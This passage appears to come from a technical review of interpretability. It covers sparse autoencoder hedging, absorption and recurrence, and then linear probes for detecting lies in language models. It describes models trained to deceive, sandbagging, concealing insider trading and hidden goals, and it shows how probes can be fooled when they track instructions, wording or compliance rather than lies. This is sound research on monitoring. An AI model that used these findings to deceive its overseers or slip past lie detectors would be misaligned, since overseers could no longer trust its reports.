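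#### Hedging

*Feature hedging* occurs when the dictionary is too small to give every feature its own latent. Chanin and colleagues demonstrate it with two features with perpendicular directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature is active in 25% of inputs. The second is active with probability 0.2 when the first is active and 0.1 otherwise. Ideally, the latent would represent the first feature and ignore the second.

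To see why it doesn't, suppose the latent is 1 when the first feature is active and 0 otherwise. The best reconstruction for each group of inputs is the group's mean, which is $0.1v_2$ without the first feature and $v_1+0.2v_2$ with it. The decoder's bias takes the first of these values, and the latent's direction supplies the difference:

$$(v_1+0.2v_2)-0.1v_2 = v_1+0.1v_2$$

Up to scale, this is the first feature's pattern-CAV from the previous section, so it mixes in correlated features for the same reason.

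The table shows what Chanin and colleagues found in four versions of the experiment.

| Relation between the features | Chance of second feature with first | Chance of second feature without first | Second feature's contribution to the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
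| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | No |
| Second occurs only with first | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | No |

With a positive correlation, the mixed latent also responds somewhat when only the second feature is active, which increases the sparsity penalty. In the calculation above, mixing reduces the squared error only from 0.1094 to 0.1075, so even a modest penalty can outweigh the gain. A negative contribution does not make the latent active more often, so the sparsity penalty has no effect on it. In the last case, the second feature never occurs alone, so mixing does not make the latent active more often either.

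With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with the weak sparsity penalty that had allowed hedging. For features in a hierarchy, however, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

#### Language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the result with a copy trained on the same text without the extra latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should have shifted along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift along random directions to account for chance.

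They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, a model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Hedging occurred in all of the dictionaries, but it was far worse in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent style-sheet files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this feature represented "rel", an attribute web pages use to link such files.

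Changing the size of the dictionary therefore reduces either absorption or hedging but increases the other. *Matryoshka* SAEs make smaller groups of latents reconstruct the activations on their own, which discourages absorption but increases hedging because each group is a small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss, which made the two errors partly cancel and improved several benchmark scores. But heavier weights on those groups worked better in a test that removes latents to correct a classifier that confuses profession with gender, and the researchers could not explain why.

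They also suspect that hedging partly explains earlier findings that SAEs do worse than simple linear probes at detecting known concepts.

### Penalties on redundant latents

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, adds a direct penalty on redundancy. His model has an encoder but no decoder, and each output $d_j$ measures how poorly an input matches a learned prototype. The loss is

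$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_j e^{-d_j} - \lambda_1\sum_j\log\mathrm{Var}(d_j) + \lambda_2\,\|\mathrm{Corr}(d)-I\|_F^2$$

The first term requires at least one prototype to match each input, the second prevents outputs from becoming constant, and the third penalises correlations between outputs. Oursland reports that without the third term, different units learned the same thing. A probe on the full model's features reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE, but he cautions that he ran few trials. The model was also small, with a single layer that learned prototypes of handwritten digits.

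A penalty on correlations would be riskier in an ordinary SAE, because real features are often correlated. Suppose a general feature is active in 25% of inputs and a specific feature is active in a fifth of those. Two latents that track these features accurately have a correlation of 0.40. If the specific latent absorbs the general one, so that the two are never active together, the correlation is only −0.11. The penalty would therefore encourage absorption.

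Penalising directions that are not perpendicular would discourage absorption here, since the absorbed direction is 45° from the general one instead of 90°. Oursland mentions a related penalty on the encoder's weights but does not use it. Such penalties also have limits, because real features need not have perpendicular directions, and a space with 2,304 dimensions cannot hold 65,536 perpendicular ones.

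### Testing latents against decoys

Even if redundancy remains, a researcher can test which latents add information about a label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the latents. Each knockoff should have the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but add nothing about the label once the real latents are known. The test has three steps:

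1. Train one classifier on all the latents and their knockoffs together, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.
2. For each latent, compute $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its weight minus that of its knockoff's weight.
3. Select the latents with $W_j\ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1$$

A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score far below their knockoffs therefore indicates how many score far above them by chance. If the knockoffs are valid, on average at most 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries.

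Enkhbayar applied the test to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It selected 129. This result does not establish his conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, because the test may miss weak effects. It also measures whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents, so two identical latents would each add nothing, even if both predict sentiment well.

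*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) distinguishes features that contribute to a prediction from those that are necessary for it. Shapley values, a common measure of importance, average a feature's contribution over every set of other features it could join, so a redundant feature can get a positive score. *MinShap* replaces the average with the minimum, which under certain conditions is zero exactly when the feature is redundant given all the others.

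The 10% guarantee is also doubtful because it requires knockoffs with the right distribution, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were Gaussian. Real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so a classifier may treat them differently from their knockoffs for reasons unrelated to sentiment. He also describes latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, although some should occur by chance under the method. He acknowledges that the test shows only a statistical association with the label. Like a probe's score, it can't show that the language model uses a latent.

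### Do the same features return in another training run?

If the features were identifiable and training found the best solution, two SAEs trained from different random starting points would learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale. Delisle and Tan (2026) tested this on ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

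In five of the models, 47–63% of all features recurred, but only 5–11% recurred among the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. Researchers would be most likely to select these 50 features for further study.

Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which cause a single direction to account for most of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. For example, two latents at 45° on either side of the direction can reconstruct a value of 1 if each has an activation of 0.71. TopK does not penalise the size of activations, so when there are spare latents, it does not favour either solution. Removing either latent leaves part of the other uncancelled, so both look important.

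An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because its activation is 1 rather than a total of 1.41. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6% to 95%. They also removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the models where the most important features had recurred less often than average, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

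The problem and the remedy don't account for all the variation between runs, because only 44–68% of all features recurred even after the dominant direction was set aside. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features recur more reliably than the individual features. The two Gaussian properties behave the same way, because the data determine the plane but not the axes within it.

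Recurrence across training runs also doesn't prove that a feature is clean. In a version of the hedging experiment where the second feature occurs only with the first, Chanin and colleagues found that the loss had a single minimum, at a mixture of the two features. Every successful run would therefore learn the same mixture.

### Training predictors to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from labelled data that cannot distinguish two explanations, like the X-rays in which every man and no woman has an effusion. Instead of choosing one explanation, their method trains several classifiers on a shared encoder and uses unlabelled images from another population to make them differ. For two classifiers with predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, the loss is

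$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1+\mathcal{L}_2+\lambda_1\,I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The terms $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ measure how well the two classifiers fit the labelled images, and the other terms use the unlabelled images. The mutual information term makes the classifiers' predictions independent of each other. The last term keeps the share of positive predictions close to an expected value, so that neither classifier can give every image the same answer. A few extra labels, ideally for images on which the classifiers disagree, then show which classifier to keep.

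This mutual information is much easier to estimate than the mutual information between two long vectors, because each prediction is a yes or no and the joint distribution of two predictions has only four entries. The method estimates these entries by averaging the predicted probabilities over a batch.

Suppose that in the unlabelled population, half the men and half the women have an effusion. The labelled data fix the answers for men with an effusion and women without one, so classifiers that use only sex and effusion can differ only on the other two groups. There are four such classifiers: one follows sex, one follows effusion, one outputs "yes" for both groups, and one outputs "no" for both. The only pair with zero mutual information is the one where one classifier follows sex and the other follows effusion. In this case, the labelled data and the penalty together recover both signals,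 but they don't show which one is the disease.

The unlabelled images must come from a population in which the correlation does not hold. If every man and no woman had an effusion in those images too, any two accurate classifiers would agree on every image, and their predictions would share 0.69 nats of mutual information. Training could then reduce the penalty only by making at least one classifier wrong on some images.

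Reversing the correlation completely would not help either. If every woman and no man had an effusion, the sex classifier and the effusion classifier would always disagree. Each prediction would determine the other, so their mutual information would again be 0.69 nats. The penalty works best when the two signals are close to independent in the unlabelled data, and someone has to know or assume this without labels for either signal.

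Real X-rays also contain many other signals. If all the training images with an effusion came from one scanner, two classifiers could achieve a low loss with one relying on sex and the other on the scanner, and neither would detect the disease. Training more classifiers makes it more likely that one of them relies on the lungs, but it also leaves more candidates to choose between using the extra labels.

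## Do probes for truth and deception track the concept or its correlate?

A language model can lie without its text showing it, so researchers have trained probes to detect lies from its activations. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows a common definition, in which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This separates lies from honest mistakes. But in a probe's training data, lies tend to come with an instruction to deceive, a role to play or a particular choice of words, and the probe may learn to detect any of these instead of the lie itself.

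### What the training examples have in common

Researchers record a model's activations, often at a middle layer, on two sets of examples and usually fit a logistic regression to distinguish the sets. Some use true and false statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the same sentence with "South Africa" in place of "Russia". Others use *instruction pairs*, in which the same text follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive.

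A probe for truth can pick up a signal that matches truth only on affirmative statements. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain one signal equal to $t$ and another equal to $tp$. The two are identical on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those may use either or both. A probe that adds them gets $2t$ on affirmative statements but zero on every negated one. A probe that uses only $tp$ ranks every false negated statement above every true negated one. Adding negated statements to the training data solves this, because only $t$ then matches the label on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found such a mixture in real language models in 2024 and separated the two directions by adding negated statements.

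In instruction pairs, the label records which instruction the model received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers insert the same statement after both instructions and leave out its last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the probe can't read whether the finished statement is true. A perfect score on these pairs shows only that the probe can tell the instructions apart.

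If the model writes its own replies, the instruction may still be a poor substitute for lying, because models don't always obey. Suppose the model lies at a rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ after the honest instruction and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ after the other, and the two are equally common. Jayabahu shows that the labels "told to lie" and "lied" then agree at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

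In his experiments, Llama 3.1 8B lied 12% of the time when told to be honest and 69% when told to deceive, so the two labels agreed in 78% of cases. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions every time, so the labels were identical and no test on those examples could show which one a probe had learned.

### When "true" and "prescribed" are the same label

A developer who has never caught a model lying has to train a truth probe on cases where the model answers truthfully. Jayabahu used a simple game to study what can go wrong. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter consistently stands for 1.

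| User | Secret bit | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe trained on those trials would be the same whichever of the two we meant it to detect. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The same problem arises with a set of X-rays in which every man and no woman has an effusion.

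On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Switching from the true to the prescribed answer exchanges the two groups of trials that AUROC compares, so every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong one. The probe's scores haven't changed, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it may have learned to detect the prescribed answer. The first score alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, but it does not show whether another probe could find the true bit.

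Jayabahu checked this by training further probes on ally and rival trials together, always with the true bit as the label. Some of the models had learned the game through rewards, and others had only been instructed to deceive rivals. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on new rival trials, at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
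|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded | 100.0 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100.0 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, second version | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, so those answers were wrong about half the time. Their ally-trained probes did not invert, which shows that aliasing makes inversion possible but not inevitable.

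Reversing the ally-trained probe would rank the rival trials correctly but the ally trials incorrectly. The jointly trained probe also can't be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role, since no such sum matches the true bit in all four rows of the first table, so the activations must contain more than those two signals.

The probe could be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. On an instructed Gemma model, a jointly trained probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe reads a computed result. But Jayabahu could not use reward to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit, so the most striking result, with perfect deception, comes from the version where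 the prompt states the bit. The jointly trained probes also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have.

Retraining a probe for each condition can create a similar false alarm. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. New probes, each trained on ally trials for one wording, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which made some wordings seem to hide the truth. A single fixed probe, trained on another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. But keeping one probe is not always better. A jointly trained probe for the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

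### Personas that state falsehoods

When a model plays a flat-earther, it states falsehoods that its character believes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes flag such statements. They count these statements as lies because the model contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this criterion because users receive the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. One could object that a sincere flat-earther isn't lying, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs is not necessarily broken.

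They wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a conspiracy theorist, a wizard from Harry Potter and a medieval physician. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character.

In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers follow the persona's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a single correlate:

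- *Likelihood*: earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model comes to find a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- *Persona belief*: the prompt says that a character privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- *Compliance*: the correct answer breaks a formatting rule, such as by using round brackets instead of square ones, and the wrong answer obeys it.

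The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones on Llama 3.3 70B. It covers eight earlier probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and von Klinski and colleagues' probe in the last row.

| What the probe learned to distinguish | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
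| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, main direction of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
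| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored well when each answer had its own prompt, but several then fell sharply. The "Did you lie?" probe dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. It scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, so the presence of text that the model would not have written itself does not fully explain the drop.

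The compliance test was the hardest. Eight of the nine earlier versions scored below chance on it, and the ninth was inverted on other tests. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this test, so, as in the secret-bit game, a probe with an AUROC of 0.032 for truth has an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance with the formatting rule.

### Breaking the correlations in the training data

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own logistic regression probe on affirmative and negated statements and on *forced-opposite questions*. For example, a prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both possible answers and labels "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the prompt. The three models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the obedient wrong answers, so the true answers in these examples are both disobedient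 and unlikely.

Forced-opposite questions would not work alone, because true answers to them always disobey the instruction and false answers always obey it. The ordinary statements follow a request to state a fact, so true ones comply with it and false ones don't. Combining the formats prevents a probe from succeeding by tracking compliance alone, as combining ally and rival trials does. The three formats have equal weight, which leaves a correlation of about one third between truth and compliance, so a probe could still rely on compliance when its evidence about truth is noisy.

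Adding these questions to statements on the same two topics raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score under a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The compliance result was expected, because the researchers designed the training data for it. The persona result is better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. Reading activations at the end-of-turn marker instead of the last word of a statement also raised the plain-text probe's score with separate prompts from 0.628 to 0.900.

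On two Gemma models, the new probe scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests, although it reached only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard in one of them. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored slightly higher on Gemma 3 under the shared persona prompt (0.934 against 0.900). On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three correlate tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. It must have been tracking some other correlate, since a set of contrasts protects only against the correlates it includes.

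Contrasts also require labelled lies, which may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes with one to ten dishonest examples. Using 340 honest examples, rather than only as many as the dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.055 on average. But they tested the probes on the same kind of dishonesty they trained them on, and a few lies of one kind would leave most correlations between dishonesty and nuisance signals in place.

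### One probe or several?

Instruction-pair probes have sometimes transferred very well to new settings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), as cited by Jayabahu, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception, including concealing insider trading. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a linear probe trained on one family of language models can detect lies in another, and that probes transfer between role-played lies and a bluffing game. But the cross-family results were mixed after controlling for length, so length may explain part of the transfer.

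Other tests have gone badly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a probe with separate directions for truth and polarity on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Its average AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression. Separating truth from negation doesn't help much if the probe fails for another reason. Probes trained on part of each test dataset averaged 0.93, so the information was available. However, these probes also read the activations at a follow-up question rather than in the original reply.

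Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is too varied for a single probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token choices. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

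That last figure is optimistic because the probe was chosen using the test labels. A probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. On artificial data where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8. Several other probes did nearly as well on some kinds of deception, which suggests that the probes share a more general signal.

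The specialised probes also differed from the standard probe on individual answers. In one scenario, the model is prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies correctly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie, much as the probes in the compliance test classified disobedience as falsehood.

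A narrower probe suits a developer worried about one known behaviour, such as a model concealing its abilities. It reduces false alarms from fiction and role-play but may miss other lies. It also needs its own contrasting examples, because a probe for lying under pressure could learn to detect the pressure rather than the lying.

### Choosing directions that carry over

Another option is to keep the training examples fixed and limit which directions in the model's activations a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using Llama 3.1 8B and one set of role-played lies. They took the top 100 principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations varied most, and trained probes on small subsets of them. The table gives the AUROC on other kinds of deception. *Sandbagging* means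 deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model judged likely to generalise | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best subset, chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The bottom row is an upper limit because its directions were chosen using labelled examples of the new deception. Its probes were trained only on the role-played lies, so its result shows that those lies contain a signal that carries over to the new deception. Limiting a probe to the directions with the largest weights in the original setting didn't help, presumably because shortcuts that work there also get large weights.

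For the middle row, a language model judge compared the examples at the two ends of each direction and rated whether the contrast was likely to apply elsewhere. This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The evidence comes from one model and one source of lies. The judge can also reject a direction only if its surface pattern is visible in the examples.

### The same words as a lie and as an honest answer

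Wording is an especially misleading correlate when a model lies about what it knows. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of this kind. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

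One study tested directions based on role-play, each the difference between a model's average activations when playing deceptive and honest characters. On three of four models, the main role-play direction ranked lies above honest replies across several datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset. A further test compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer," which on Llama included 78 lies and 112 honest replies. In this test, the role-play directions at the middle layer of Llama and Qwen did no better than random directions could, so their earlier success on these lies came mainly from the wording.

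Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction using denials with the same wording. They inserted these denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference in average activations between the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. It may still track differences between the questions rather than deception, since a classifier that read only the questions could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

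In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report better results from a much larger experiment. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many include a follow-up question about whether the previous answer was accurate, and the data contain both "yes" and "no" replies after both honest and dishonest answers. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the word "yes" nor the honesty of the first answer alone predicts whether the final reply is a lie, so a probe has to take both into account.

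They then took two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have it and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The models' activations may differ in ways unrelated to lying, but the probe wasn't trained to tell these two models apart. Most of the lies in its training data contradicted something earlier in the transcript, so detecting a lie about a hidden goal required generalizing to a different kind of lie. The same approach also detected sabotage by AI agents. But the probe was a small neural network that used activations from several layers and many tokens, so its success can't be credited to the varied training data alone.

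At its preset threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the lying model's denials and 3% of the honest model's. At the same rates, if only 10 in 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would catch about nine of them and falsely flag about 300 honest ones.
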